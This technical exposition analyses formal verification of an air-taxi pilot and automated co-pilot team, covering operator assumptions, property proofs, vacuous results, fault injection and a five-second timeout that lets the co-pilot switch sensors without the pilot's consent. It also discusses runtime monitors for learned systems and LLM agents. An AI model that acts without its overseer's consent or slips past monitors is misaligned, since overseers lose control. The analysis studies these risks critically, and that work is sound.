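The team's analysis revealed one mistake in the co-pilot's requirements and one in the pilot's. In the co-pilot's rule for recommending a sensor, an error in the parentheses changed the order of operations. In the pilot's requirements, the pilot chose a landing site one step after the options were ready, which was too late. An engineer can correct either mistake by editing the model. But the second correction presumably requires the pilot to choose sooner, and editing the model does not change how quickly a real pilot chooses.

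### What the pilot has to do

The main operator assumption is that the pilot responds when the co-pilot reports an unreliable sensor. For GPS, the formula is

G (prev(GPS reported unreliable) ⇔ (answer = Agree ∨ answer = Disagree))

The symbol ∨ means "or". In words, the pilot answers Agree or Disagree at a step exactly when the co-pilot reported GPS as unreliable one step earlier. The first step has no earlier step, so the model assumes no such report was made. Lidar and the IMU have matching formulas.

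The "if and only if" rules out two of the four possible combinations:

| GPS reported unreliable one step ago? | Pilot answers now? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no, the answer is missing or late |
| no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no, the answer is unprompted |

A pilot who takes three steps to answer an alert violates the assumption at the first step without an answer, and answering later does not undo the violation. A pilot who answers in the same step the alert first appears also violates it, because there was no alert one step earlier.

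The assumption applies at every step, so it requires more answers from the pilot than its wording suggests. If GPS stays unreliable for 20 steps, the pilot has to answer 20 times, even if the aircraft has switched to Lidar in the meantime. No real pilot would keep pressing a button at every step. An interface could have the same effect by holding the pilot's last answer until the alert ends, so the pilot would need to press the button only once.

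The pilot is free to choose either answer, so the proof covers a pilot who always agrees, one who always disagrees and one who answers at random. This is a strength, because assuming that pilots judge sensors correctly would be much harder to justify than assuming that they respond to alerts.

### Which assumptions the interface can enforce

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the interface can enforce some of the model's requirements for the pilot. One requirement is that the pilot may command an aborted landing only during the landing phase. The display could enforce this by greying out the command at all other times. The first row of the table is their example, and the other rows apply the same test to the answers about sensors.

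| What the model expects of the pilot | Can the interface enforce it? |
|---|---|
| aborts a landing only during the landing phase | yes, by greying out the command at other times |
| answers only when there is an alert | yes, by showing the Agree and Disagree buttons only then |
| keeps answering for as long as the alert lasts | yes, by holding the last answer |
| gives a first answer to every alert | no |
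| gives it within one step | no |

When the interface enforces an expectation, the operator assumption becomes a requirement on the display's software, which engineers can verify like any other program. But enforcement can create a new hazard, because greying out a command limits the pilot's authority, one of the conditions that Leveson linked to mode confusion. If the weight-on-wheels sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft had landed, a display that relied on it would grey out the abort command when the pilot might need it.

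For the last two rows, designers can make an alert louder or harder to overlook, but they can't guarantee that the pilot will press the button. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest validating such expectations with a human operator in a simulator.

### From GPS failure to a new sensor

The co-pilot keeps track of two sensors at each step. The *active* sensor is the one in use, and the *recommended* sensor is the one it suggests using next. As long as the active sensor is reliable, the two are the same. The rule for choosing the active sensor is:

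- If the co-pilot had no sensor to recommend one step ago, keep the active sensor.
- Otherwise, if the pilot now agrees that the active sensor is unreliable, switch to the sensor recommended one step ago.
- Otherwise, keep the active sensor.

Suppose GPS fails at step 2, and the pilot accepts the co-pilot's assessment:

| Step | Co-pilot reports GPS as | Pilot's answer about GPS | Recommended | Active |
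|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reliable | none | GPS | GPS |
| 2 | unreliable | none | Lidar | GPS |
| 3 | unreliable | Agree | Lidar | Lidar |

At step 2, the pilot does not answer yet because GPS was still reliable at step 1. The aircraft therefore uses GPS for one more step after the co-pilot finds it unreliable. At step 3, the pilot agrees, and the second part of the rule makes Lidar the active sensor. If the pilot had disagreed, the third part would have applied and GPS would have remained active.

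### Nine properties of the team

Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine properties that they proved with AGREE, all about the position sensors. The table groups them by subject, and the last column shows which requirements each property follows from.

| Subject | Property | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 1. The pilot responds to alerts about unreliable sensors. | the operator assumption |
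| Cross-checking | 2, 3 and 4. GPS cannot be the only reliable sensor, and neither can Lidar or the IMU. | the definition of "reliable" |
| Recommending | 5. Unless the active sensor becomes unreliable, the co-pilot recommends keeping it. | the co-pilot's rules |
| Switching | 6. If the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable and the co-pilot has recommended another, the recommended one becomes active. | the co-pilot's rules |
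| Switching | 7. If the pilot disagrees, the active sensor does not change. | the co-pilot's rules |
| Switching | 9. The active sensor is always one of those on board. | the co-pilot's rules |
| Using an unreliable sensor | 8. An unreliable sensor is active only if the pilot disagreed, it has just become unreliable, or no sensor was reliable one step ago. | the operator assumption and the co-pilot's rules |

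Property 1 restates the operator assumption, so proving it adds nothing new. Properties 2 to 4 are sanity checks. The co-pilot counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. If GPS and Lidar are close enough, both count as reliable, so there is never exactly one reliable sensor.

Only properties 1 and 8 depend on what the pilot does. The other seven would hold even if the pilot pressed buttons at random or did nothing. Ganeriwala and colleagues later allowed the pilot to stay silent in an extended version of the model, and only the counterparts of properties 1 and 8 failed.

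### Why property 8 holds

Property 8 is the most informative of the nine because neither party can guarantee it alone. For GPS, it is

G ((active = GPS ∧ GPS unreliable) → (answer = Disagree ∨ prev(GPS reliable) ∨ ¬prev(some sensor reliable)))

The right-hand side gives three acceptable reasons for still using an unreliable GPS. To see why one of them always applies, suppose that GPS is active and unreliable, and that the second and third reasons do not apply. Then GPS was already unreliable one step ago, and some other sensor was reliable. It remains to show that the pilot disagreed.

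1. The co-pilot reported GPS as unreliable one step ago. By the operator assumption, the pilot now answers either Agree or Disagree.
2. The co-pilot's requirements have it recommend a reliable sensor when the active one is unreliable and another is available. Whichever sensor it recommended one step ago, it was not GPS.
3. If GPS was already active one step ago, an answer of Agree would have switched the aircraft to the recommended sensor. GPS is still active, so the pilot must have answered Disagree.
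4. If a different sensor was active one step ago, GPS could have become active only by being the recommended sensor, which line 2 rules out. This case cannot occur.

At the first step, the model treats GPS as having been reliable before, so the second reason applies.

The argument uses the pilot only in line 1, where it relies on half of the operator assumption, that the pilot answers after an alert. The other half, that the pilot otherwise stays silent, is not needed. Under these rules, an unprompted Agree about a reliable active sensor does nothing, because the co-pilot is recommending that same sensor. The team could probably drop this second half without losing property 8.

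Property 8 also allows the aircraft to use an unreliable sensor for as long as the pilot keeps disagreeing or no sensor is reliable. The aircraft can also switch to Lidar at the moment Lidar fails, since the co-pilot made its recommendation one step earlier. The property still holds in that case because Lidar has "just become unreliable".

### When two sensors share an error

All of this depends on what "reliable" means. The co-pilot compares the horizontal and vertical positions the sensors report, using limits that depend on the aircraft's height above the ground. If two sensors agree within those limits, it counts both as reliable, even if both are wrong.

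Suppose the horizontal limit is 50 metres, and Lidar and the IMU share an error of about 200 metres:

| Sensor | Distance from the true position | Agrees with | Co-pilot's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 5 metres | neither | unreliable |
| Lidar | 200 metres | IMU | reliable |
| IMU | 210 metres, in the same direction | Lidar | reliable |

The co-pilot reports GPS as unreliable and recommends Lidar. The pilot agrees, and the aircraft switches from the only correct sensor to a wrong one. All nine properties hold throughout, because none of them refers to the aircraft's true position.

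Such an error could arise if engineers used Lidar to correct the IMU. An inertial unit calculates its position by adding up movements from a known starting point, so Lidar's errors would carry over into its estimates. The Royal Majesty's position alarm failed for a similar reason, because it compared two positions calculated from the same compass and speed inputs. Ganeriwala and colleagues presume in the scenario that Lidar and the IMU are more reliable than GPS, but they acknowledge that these sensors can also be wrong.

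Something similar happened in flight on 5 November 2014, after a Lufthansa Airbus A321 left Bilbao with 109 passengers. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* records that one sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees and another at 4.6 degrees a minute later. The security firm Pen Test Partners explains that the flight computers compared the three readings and discarded the only valid one. The computers then responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall, which is corrected by lowering the nose.

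The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, describes how the co-pilot noticed an irregularity on the airspeed scale and disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft began to descend. Nobody was hurt. A month later, according to the incident summary *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, Airbus warned airlines that sensors blocked at the same angle could cause a continuous dive that pulling back on the sidestick might not stop. It recommended responding by turning off two of the three units that process air data.

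The AHMIIAS team could prove a property about the true position if they assumed that at most one sensor is wrong at a time and that every correct sensor reads within 20 metres of the true position. Any two sensors that agree would then include at least one correct sensor. With an agreement limit of 50 metres, every sensor that the co-pilot counts as reliable would therefore read within 50 + 20 = 70 metres of the true position. This guarantee would be much more useful to a passenger than properties 2 to 4, but it requires evidence that the sensors do not fail together.

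AGREE cannot supply this evidence. Neogi and colleagues report that a team at Iowa State University similarly concluded that model-based safety analysis in general cannot be trusted if the model leaves out a dangerous scenario. In their slides, they single out common-cause failures as needing careful thought in new human-machine teams. They also write that "Design assurance will keep you happy, but dissimilarity will keep you alive," as an argument for using different kinds of equipment.

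The pilot can also check the sensors by sight. A pilot who looks out of the window and recognises a landmark may realise that GPS is right and the other two sensors are wrong. Property 7 then protects the aircraft by requiring it to keep using GPS if the pilot answers Disagree. But the operator assumption gives the pilot only one step to look, decide and answer.

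## Checking that the co-pilot's program keeps its side of the contract

The proofs about the air taxi's crew rely on the co-pilot's contract, not its program, so they apply to a flight only if the program does what the contract states. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis therefore treats checking the co-pilot as a separate job. Engineers are better placed to do this than to check anything involving the pilot, because they can read and change the co-pilot's program.

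### How a Soar program decides what to do

A Soar program consists of if-then rules and a working memory, which holds current facts such as the throttle setting and the error of each sensor. The rules choose among possible actions. (Soar programmers call these "operators", a term unrelated to the human operator.) The program repeats one cycle for as long as it runs:

1. Flight data and the pilot's answers arrive in working memory.
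2. Rules whose conditions match the facts propose actions. If the GPS error exceeds its limit, for instance, a rule proposes the action "GPS error over limit".
3. A fixed decision procedure compares the proposals, using preferences that the rules have attached to them, and selects one.
4. Further rules apply the selected action, for example by marking a sensor as unreliable.

The cycle can get stuck, and the Soar manual lists three kinds of impasse. The program may have no new proposal, too little information to choose between several proposals, or no instructions for applying the action it selected. Soar then sets up a smaller problem, which the program works on to find a way to continue.

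Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose Soar partly because its rules are statements in logic, which makes them suitable for verification. Their co-pilot has seven groups of rules, covering start-up, error detection, unreliable sensors, landing, aborted landing, touchdown and idling.

### Translating the take-off rule

The model checker nuXmv has its own input language, so the team wrote a translator. Bhattacharyya, NASA's Natasha Neogi and others had built its forerunner for Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. They tested it on an automated co-pilot with 15 rules for take-offs, including take-offs in which an engine fails. To keep Soar from reaching an impasse when nothing was happening, the programmers had added a counter that kept going up. In the flight simulator, something always happened before the counter grew too large. Using Uppaal, they found that it would go out of range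 if the wait was long enough, so the co-pilot could in effect time out during a quiet spell.

The published example of the newer translator is a rule that proposes taking off:

| Part of the Soar rule | In the nuXmv model |
|---|---|
| the current state has the name "takeoff" | state_name = takeoff |
| the flight mode is vertical | state_flight-mode = vertical |
| the throttle, read from the flight data, is below 0.9 | state_io_throttle < 0.9 |
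| then propose the action "takeoff" | next (state_operator_name) = takeoff |
| (nothing) | otherwise, keep the current action |

The translator first replaces Soar's shorthand with full variable names. It then turns the rule's conditions into conditions for a change of state, and the rule's effects into new values. The translator adds the last row because the model has to specify what happens when the conditions are false. The model also has two phases, Start and Run, which imitate how Soar alternates between selecting an action and applying it.

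The translation loses the most information about how Soar selects between rules. nuXmv goes down a list of conditions and uses the first one that is true, so the translator puts rules with priority at the top and the others at the bottom. Soar's preferences can express more than this ordering. If two rules without priority match at once, Soar may reach an impasse, but the model takes whichever rule comes first in the list. Verifying the model without finding an error therefore doesn't show that the co-pilot never reaches such an impasse. The analyst could rule this out by showing, for each pair of rules without priority, that their conditions are never true together.

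Translating by hand is also unattractive. Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, converted three small programs to nuXmv's language by hand. In the simplest, an agent eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty, and eats first if it is both. They found the work tedious and error-prone even at this size, left out learning, and did not run automated verification. They plan to write a compiler.

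### Fifty queries and a simulated aircraft

The team ran 24 queries for the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing. The sensor queries took between 6 and 67 steps of execution and the landing queries between 44 and 140, presumably because the flight has to reach the landing before anyone can abort it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues sort the queries into five kinds:

| Kind | Example |
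|---|---|
| Reachability | F (altitude > 10,000) |
| Invariant | the throttle setting is never above 1.0 |
| Response to an event | G (GPS error over limit → F sensor marked unreliable) |
| Normal operation | the change to horizontal flight at a certain throttle setting |
| Unusual situations | the switch to Lidar before a counter passes 5 |

The first example is stronger than the syringe pump's reachability properties, because every run of the model has to get there.

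The co-pilot's rules react to altitude, speed and sensor errors but do not determine how the aircraft responds. The team therefore added an *input template*, based on the AW609 in the X-Plane flight simulator. The template relates the throttle to the altitude, for example, and sets the thresholds for sensor errors. When the team left it out, nuXmv returned counterexamples that the template rules out. In one, the altitude stayed at zero with the throttle at its highest value. In another, the sensors went wrong and then recovered before the co-pilot diagnosed the fault.

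The first is easy to dismiss, at least for an aircraft in working order. The second looks quite realistic, because GPS reception between tall buildings can fail for a moment and come back, which is close to the scenario the team set out to study. A co-pilot might then ask the pilot about a fault that no longer exists.

Rushby's autopilot model could safely include impossible flights, because they only added behaviour to the search. But each line of the input template removes behaviour from the search, so a wrong line can hide a fault. The checks on the program therefore depend on the rules and on the accuracy of the template, which in turn depends on the flight simulator.

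### Nine findings

The project's formal analysis and simulation together turned up nine errors.

| Type | Error |
|---|---|
| Co-pilot design | no rule for the pilot's answer of Agree or Disagree, which other software was handling |
| Co-pilot design | rules for a throttle below 0.9 and above 0.9, but none for exactly 0.9, so that the throttle went above 1.0 |
| Co-pilot design | no rule for the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
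| Co-pilot design | nothing to set the abort command back to "no" after the co-pilot had dealt with it |
| Co-pilot design | no check that a sensor is reliable before recommending a switch to it |
| Translation | the model included an internal Soar variable that it did not need |
| Translation | some variables had the type "whole number" although they held fractions |
| Co-pilot's requirements | misplaced parentheses in the rule for recommending a sensor |
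| Operator's "requirements" | the pilot chose a landing site one step too late |

Three of the five design errors concern the pilot's input: an answer, a selection and a command. This supports the project's premise that the exchange between pilot and machine needs checking as much as the machine's own reasoning. Simulation can easily miss the throttle error, since a test flight exposes it only if the throttle is at exactly 0.9.

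The missing reliability check directly breaches the contract. It removes a step from the proof of property 8, the limit on using an unreliable sensor, because that proof relied on the co-pilot recommending only reliable sensors.

Property 8 still holds in this aircraft, provided that the program determines reliability in the same way as the contract. Properties 2 to 4 imply that there is never just one reliable sensor, so when GPS is unreliable, Lidar and the IMU are either both reliable, in which case the co-pilot can safely recommend either, or both unreliable, in which case property 8 holds because no sensor is reliable. The flaw still matters to the pilot, who may be advised to switch from one unreliable sensor to another. With a fourth sensor, property 8 could fail, because the program could recommend Lidar when GPS and Lidar are both unreliable but the other two sensors agree.

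nuXmv did not find this error. The team noticed it while working out how to express the contract's requirements in nuXmv's terms, which meant comparing the two designs closely.

### Proofs that came back too quickly

A Soar programmer does not declare whether a variable holds whole numbers, fractions or names, so the translator has to infer the type from all the rules. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that one wrong type declaration, such as the one for the air brake, resulted in a pass for every property that should have failed.

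The likely explanation is a contradiction. Suppose a rule sets the air brake to 0.5, but the model declares the air brake a whole number. No next state can satisfy both, so the run cannot continue. A model checker tests such properties on complete runs. If there are none, "in every run, the throttle stays below 1.0" and "in every run, the throttle goes above 1.0" are both true. The team became suspicious because the proofs finished immediately.

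Speed is an unreliable warning sign, since some sound proofs are also quick. An analyst can test for vacuous proofs deliberately. For the property that a GPS error always leads to an unreliable mark, four tests would be useful:

| Test | Result in a sound model | What the opposite result means |
|---|---|---|
| check G (false), which no run can satisfy | fails | the model has no complete runs |
| check that every reachable state has a next state | passes | some runs stop early and drop out of the search |
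| check G ¬(GPS error over limit) | fails | the error never occurs in the model |
| delete the rule that marks GPS as unreliable, then check the property again | fails | the property passes whatever the rule does |

The first test would probably have caught the air-brake problem in seconds. It is not enough alone, because a contradiction may rule out only some runs, such as those in which the pilot aborts a landing. The remaining runs would still make G (false) fail, as it should, so the test would not reveal the contradiction.

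### A contract with no exact counterpart

The contract and the program also differ in what they describe. The team designed the first version of the program in parallel with the AGREE model, and the program ended up with no notion of a recommended sensor. The contract's rule for the active sensor refers to the sensor recommended one step ago, so the team could not state that rule about the program. AGREE's formulas also refer to variables' past values, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues found awkward to express in nuXmv. That problem is easier to fix than the missing concept, because a modeller can add a variable that stores the previous value.

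The team checked the closest property they could express:

(sensor to use = none) U (answer = Agree ∧ some sensor's error is over its limit)

In words, the program does not choose a new sensor until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. nuXmv verified this, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not a perfect semantic match" for the contract. It leaves out a good deal:

| What the contract requires | Does the nuXmv property cover it? |
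|---|---|
| no switch before the pilot agrees | yes, up to the first agreement |
| a switch when the pilot agrees and the co-pilot has recommended another sensor | no |
| a switch to the recommended sensor and no other | no |
| no switch if the pilot disagrees about a later fault | no |

In one respect the property is too strong. The formula p U q requires q to become true at some point, so it fails in any run in which the pilot never agrees or no sensor ever goes wrong. Since the property passed, every complete run of the model must include a faulty sensor and a pilot who agrees. The AGREE proof covered a pilot who always disagrees, and this check does not. The formula

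G p ∨ (p U q)

would fit the intent better, because it also accepts runs in which the pilot never agrees and the program never switches.

The checks also cover only the Soar rules. A separate Java program calculates the differences between the sensors' positions and finds routes to other landing sites, and none of the 50 queries would detect a mistake in its arithmetic. Its timing also caused trouble, because commands from Soar took a while to have an effect and the co-pilot issued them again in the meantime. The team fixed this by storing a copy of the last command.

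Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose to build future programs from the interface and requirements in the architecture model, and to keep the programs and the model consistent. Until then, the argument from program to contract to team has a gap in the middle, which they filled with judgement.

### A formula that one step can satisfy

For normal operation and unusual situations, Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the pattern F (X p → q), which they explain as "next p leads to q". Read literally, the formula is much weaker. It requires only that, at some step in the run, q is true if p is true at the next step. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a single step after which p is false is enough to satisfy the formula.

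Let p be "GPS error over limit" and q be "GPS marked unreliable", and take a broken co-pilot that never marks anything:

| Step | p: error over limit | q: marked unreliable | X p → q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | true, because there is no error at step 2 |
| 2 | no | no | false |
| 3 and after | yes | no | false |

Step 1 satisfies F (X p → q) before any error has occurred. The response formula G (p → F q) fails at step 3, where an error occurs and no mark ever follows.

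The printed pattern may be loose shorthand, especially since the same list gives the correct response formula for the GPS error. The project's public repository, NASA's *AHMIIAS*, has a folder of verification models and scripts. The formulas there would show whether the pattern is shorthand, and they are worth reading before relying on the 50 results.

### If the co-pilot were a neural network

The team could find its mistakes because people can read Soar rules. Suppose a later air taxi has a camera and a neural network that looks for obstacles on the landing pad, so that the co-pilot can notice the damaged vehicle as well. The method of the team proof would still work, since AGREE uses only contracts, but the translator couldn't handle the network because it has no rules to translate.

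*Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, gives three reasons why vision networks are hard to analyse: they have thousands or millions of parameters, they are sensitive to small changes in their surroundings, and they have no formal specification, because engineers train them on labelled examples. The lack of a specification is the worst of these for a contract. "The co-pilot reports every blocked pad" is a clear requirement in English, but nobody can write a formula over camera pixels that defines a blocked pad.

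*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a surrogate, a model of the observations that the system could receive in each state. The method divides the possible starting states into small cells and computes bounds for each cell on the observations, the controller's responses and the states that follow. If no unsafe state lies within the bounds, the system is safe for every observation the surrogate can produce. This result does not cover fog if the surrogate never produces it, so the method has the same weakness as the AW609's input template.

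Another option is to accept a contract that holds only with some probability. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a run satisfies a contract with assumption A and guarantee G if A → G is true. Such contracts can still support a team property. If the co-pilot satisfies its contract in 99% of runs and the pilot in 98%, both do so in at least 97%, even if their failures tend to occur together:

P(both hold) ≥ 1 − (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.97

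However, a run in which the assumption is false counts as satisfying the contract. Suppose the contract assumes a clear view of the pad, and only 5% of the simulated runs have one. The network could misjudge every pad it sees clearly and still satisfy the contract with a probability of 95%. This is the statistical version of a vacuous proof, and it can be avoided by reporting how often the guarantee holds among only the runs in which the assumption is true.

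Engineers can also check a contract during operation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) does this for agents built on language models, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Its system, ContrAgent, treats the sequence of tool calls as the agent's behaviour and compares it with guarantees such as G (trigger → F response), which means that every trigger must eventually be followed by a response. For example, a co-pilot might have to inform the pilot whenever a sensor becomes unreliable. A cockpit contract would also need a time limit, because under "eventually" a missing response counts only as pending while the session continues.

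A monitor is most useful if the system can respond safely to its alarm. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplex architecture, in which the monitor switches control to a trusted controller when it detects a violation. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller, but not the network.

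Before AHMIIAS, Collins Aerospace built a similar demonstration for a neural network that taxis an aircraft. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), separate monitors use inertial data, GPS and conventional computer vision. A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager can let the aircraft proceed, slow it or halt it. The engineers generated both from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the system stayed safe when the network had defects.

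The design also monitors the network's own confidence, which is probably the weakest signal it uses. *GURU* (2026) cites evidence that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty get worse when conditions differ from those in its training data, which is when an independent check matters most. Monitors can also be hard to write for camera-based systems, which may have no simple variables to check. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines its conditions on learned representations of what the system perceives. This makes it possible to state requirements such as "the gripper does not drop the object", but the monitor then depends on a learned component too.

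An air taxi approaching a blocked pad cannot stop the way a taxiing aircraft can, and in the AHMIIAS design the natural fallback is the pilot. A simplex architecture for the air taxi would therefore depend on another assumption about the operator, that the pilot notices the alarm and takes control in time.

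## What happens when the pilot does not respond, or the co-pilot learns

The proofs about the air taxi's crew assume a pilot who answers every alert one step after it appears. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expected that a pilot with a high workload might not, and planned to study this with AMASE, a tool that adds failures to an AGREE model. Ganeriwala and colleagues carried out the study. They also extended the co-pilot so that it can change sensors without waiting for an answer and learn when the pilot wants an alert.

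### Breaking a component on purpose

Stewart, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering*, demonstrate AMASE on an aircraft's wheel brakes. A sensor on the brake pedal sends the pedal's position to the brake computer, and the sensor's contract guarantees that the electrical signal matches the pedal. The analyst attaches a fault to the sensor, in this case one that inverts the signal. AMASE then redefines the sensor's output:

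output = if the fault is active then the inverted signal, else the normal signal

The brake computer's contract stays the same. The computer receives a signal that the pedal is down and commands braking, as its contract requires, so the wheels brake although the pilot has not touched the pedal. The analyst doesn't have to describe how the error spreads, because the other components' contracts already determine that.

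The analyst also limits the search to a maximum number of simultaneous faults or to combinations above a certain probability. AMASE can return one counterexample or list all the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that break a property. The inverted pedal signal alone can break a braking property, so the sensor is a single point of failure. Stewart and colleagues suggest adding a monitor that compares the signal with the pedal, or fitting three sensors with voting.

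Without a probability limit, AMASE ran out of memory on another braking property while listing combinations of up to five faults, after finding more than 1.5 million. A limit of one in a billion left 8 single faults and 3,665 pairs.

Engineers take the probabilities for hardware from specification sheets, but pilots have no such sheet. The calculation also treats most faults as independent, which is doubtful when the fault is a pilot failing to respond. Neogi and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania State University simulation of a drone delivery service in which a higher task load delayed monitoring until it was too late to help. If a position sensor fails on one flight in 1,000 and a pilot normally misses one alert in 100, multiplying the two predicts that both happen on one flight in 100,000. But if the sensor failure keeps the pilot so busy that they miss one alert in five, both happen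 on one flight in 5,000.

### The silent pilot

Ganeriwala and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only what happens if the pilot stays silent, not how often it happens. Their fault replaces the pilot's answer with "neutral" even though an alert is active. The extended model also sorts each sensor's error into four ranges, from Normal through level 1 and level 2 to Safety, which contains the largest errors. AMASE returned a counterexample with two steps:

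| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active sensor | GPS | GPS |
| GPS error | level 1 | level 2 |
| Co-pilot's assessment of GPS | unreliable | unreliable |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | GPS (a starting value) | Lidar |
| Pilot's answer | none | none |
| Pilot's fault | inactive | active |
| Limit on using an unreliable sensor (property 8) | holds | fails |

The pilot's silence at step 0 is normal because there was no earlier alert to answer. At step 1 the pilot should answer but doesn't. The co-pilot has recommended Lidar, but under its rule it can switch only if the pilot agrees, so GPS stays in use. Property 8 allows this in three cases, and none of them applies: the pilot has not disagreed, GPS did not become unreliable just now, and a reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

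Property 1, that the pilot responds to alerts, also fails, but only because the fault is that the pilot does not respond. Ganeriwala and colleagues say that the property should be reconsidered if the assumptions about the pilot change. The failure of property 8 is more useful because it shows the effect of the pilot's silence. Under the co-pilot's rule, the aircraft would keep using GPS as long as the pilot said nothing, however large the error became.

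Davis also cites a delayed response as an example of a fault the team analysed. A pilot who answers three steps late leaves the bad sensor in use for those three steps, which is a much milder failure if the steps are short.

The pilot is therefore a single point of failure for property 8, like the pedal sensor in the brakes. Voting is not an option because the air taxi has only one pilot. The remaining possibility is to design the system to depend less on the pilot's answer.

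### Switching after five seconds

In the 2025 version, the co-pilot can switch from an unreliable sensor to a reliable one if the pilot does not respond within five seconds. When a reliable alternative exists, the outcomes are:

| Pilot's answer about the active sensor | Original design | With the timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | switch | switch |
| Disagree | no change | no change |
| none for five seconds | no change | switch |

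Ganeriwala and colleagues also require the error to be "within a safety threshold" before the co-pilot switches by itself, but the meaning of this condition is unclear. Elsewhere they use almost the same words for the Safety range, where the co-pilot always alerts the pilot. If they mean that range here, the timeout would not have helped in their own counterexample, where the error reached only level 2. If they mean that the error must be small enough to be safe, the timeout could have helped there, but it would not apply to the largest errors, when it is most needed.

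They report that the switch worked in simulator trials without input from the pilot. They do not report a formal proof of it, and the requirements they describe for the architecture model do not include it.

An engineer could add it to the model fairly easily. Let c count the consecutive steps in which the pilot owes an answer about the active sensor and gives none, and let N be the number of steps in five seconds. The co-pilot switches when c reaches N, whatever the size of the error. Property 8 for GPS then becomes

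G ((active = GPS ∧ GPS unreliable) → (answer = Disagree ∨ prev(GPS reliable) ∨ ¬prev(some sensor reliable) ∨ c < N))

The last part is new, and allows an unreliable GPS to stay active during the five seconds. Unlike the earlier proof, this one does not assume that the pilot answers. If the pilot neither agrees nor disagrees, c rises until the co-pilot switches to the sensor it recommended, which is never one it classifies as unreliable.

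After this change, some earlier results no longer apply. The original contract and the property that nuXmv checked on the Soar program both forbid a switch before the pilot agrees. A switch made because the pilot did not respond in time violates both, so the team would have to rewrite these requirements and prove them again.

### Does the pilot still have the final say?

Ganeriwala and colleagues write that the pilot "retains ultimate authority over final decisions". This is true in that the pilot can still prevent the switch by answering Disagree in time. But the co-pilot originally needed the pilot's consent, and with the timeout it switches unless the pilot objects within five seconds. A pilot who is looking out of the window for a landmark to check whether GPS is right may not answer before the co-pilot switches.

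The case for the timeout is that silence is poor evidence of an opinion. The pilot may be ill, or busy with the landing, and meanwhile the aircraft is navigating by a sensor that the co-pilot has good reason to distrust. Whether switching is better on average depends on p, the probability that the co-pilot is right about the sensors when the pilot is silent. Switching is better if

p × (harm from keeping a bad sensor) > (1 − p) × (harm from leaving a good one)

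If the two harms are equal, the probability p that the co-pilot is right only has to exceed one half. If leaving a good sensor is ten times as harmful, p must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. Ganeriwala and colleagues do not estimate p or explain why they chose five seconds.

The argument against the timeout is strongest when Lidar and the IMU share an error and GPS is the only correct sensor. The original design kept GPS if the pilot did not respond, but the timeout switches to one of the wrong sensors. The pilot may also not notice the switch, as happened with a similar change on the Royal Majesty.

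Pilots have a better routine for handovers. In *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, Rushby points out that they hand over control explicitly, with the words "your airplane" and "my airplane", while current automation hands the pilot a difficult situation without warning. He wants automation to at least make a structured handover. Here the co-pilot takes over a decision instead of giving one up, but a clear announcement that stays on the display until the pilot acknowledges it would serve the same purpose. Rushby also warns that people in emergencies are often fixed on a wrong idea, though sometimes they are right and the machine should take their advice. The timeout doesn't help when the pilot is fixed on a wrong idea, because that pilot will presumably press Disagree.

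Two details of the interface would need care. In the 2025 model, the pilot's answer applies to whichever sensor is active. If the pilot presses Disagree to mean "GPS is fine" but does so half a second too late, the active sensor is already Lidar, and the answer would count as "Lidar is fine". The original model avoids this by having a separate answer for each sensor. The display also has to store a refusal for as long as the alert lasts. Otherwise the count would restart after the pilot pressed Disagree, and the co-pilot would override the pilot's explicit decision five seconds later.

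### Learning when to alert

A pilot who gets too many alerts may stop answering them, so it makes sense to let the co-pilot learn which ones the pilot wants. Ganeriwala and colleagues restrict this learning to the middle of the error scale:

| Error range | Does the co-pilot alert the pilot? | Can learning change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | never | no |
| Level 1 | depends on the learned preference | yes |
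| Level 2 | depends on the learned preference | yes |
| Safety | always | no |

The co-pilot learns a separate preference, "warn" or "do not warn", for each sensor at each of two levels. With three sensors, it has six preferences, so learning can produce only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of alerts. As long as the program keeps the rule for warning about errors in the Safety range separate from the learned preferences, the co-pilot cannot learn not to warn about those errors.

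Learning can still do harm within the limit. A pilot who dislikes alerts can train the co-pilot to give none at level 1 or level 2 for any sensor. Without an alert to start the five seconds, the automatic switch would presumably not happen at those levels either.

Learning may make property 8 easier to satisfy. The contracts require the co-pilot to count a sensor as reliable in the Normal range and unreliable in the Safety range, but they do not specify how to classify the levels in between. If the learned preference also decides whether a sensor counts as unreliable at those levels, a co-pilot that has learned not to warn will classify a sensor with a level 2 error as reliable. Property 8 would then hold even if that sensor were used, because it limits only the use of *unreliable* sensors.

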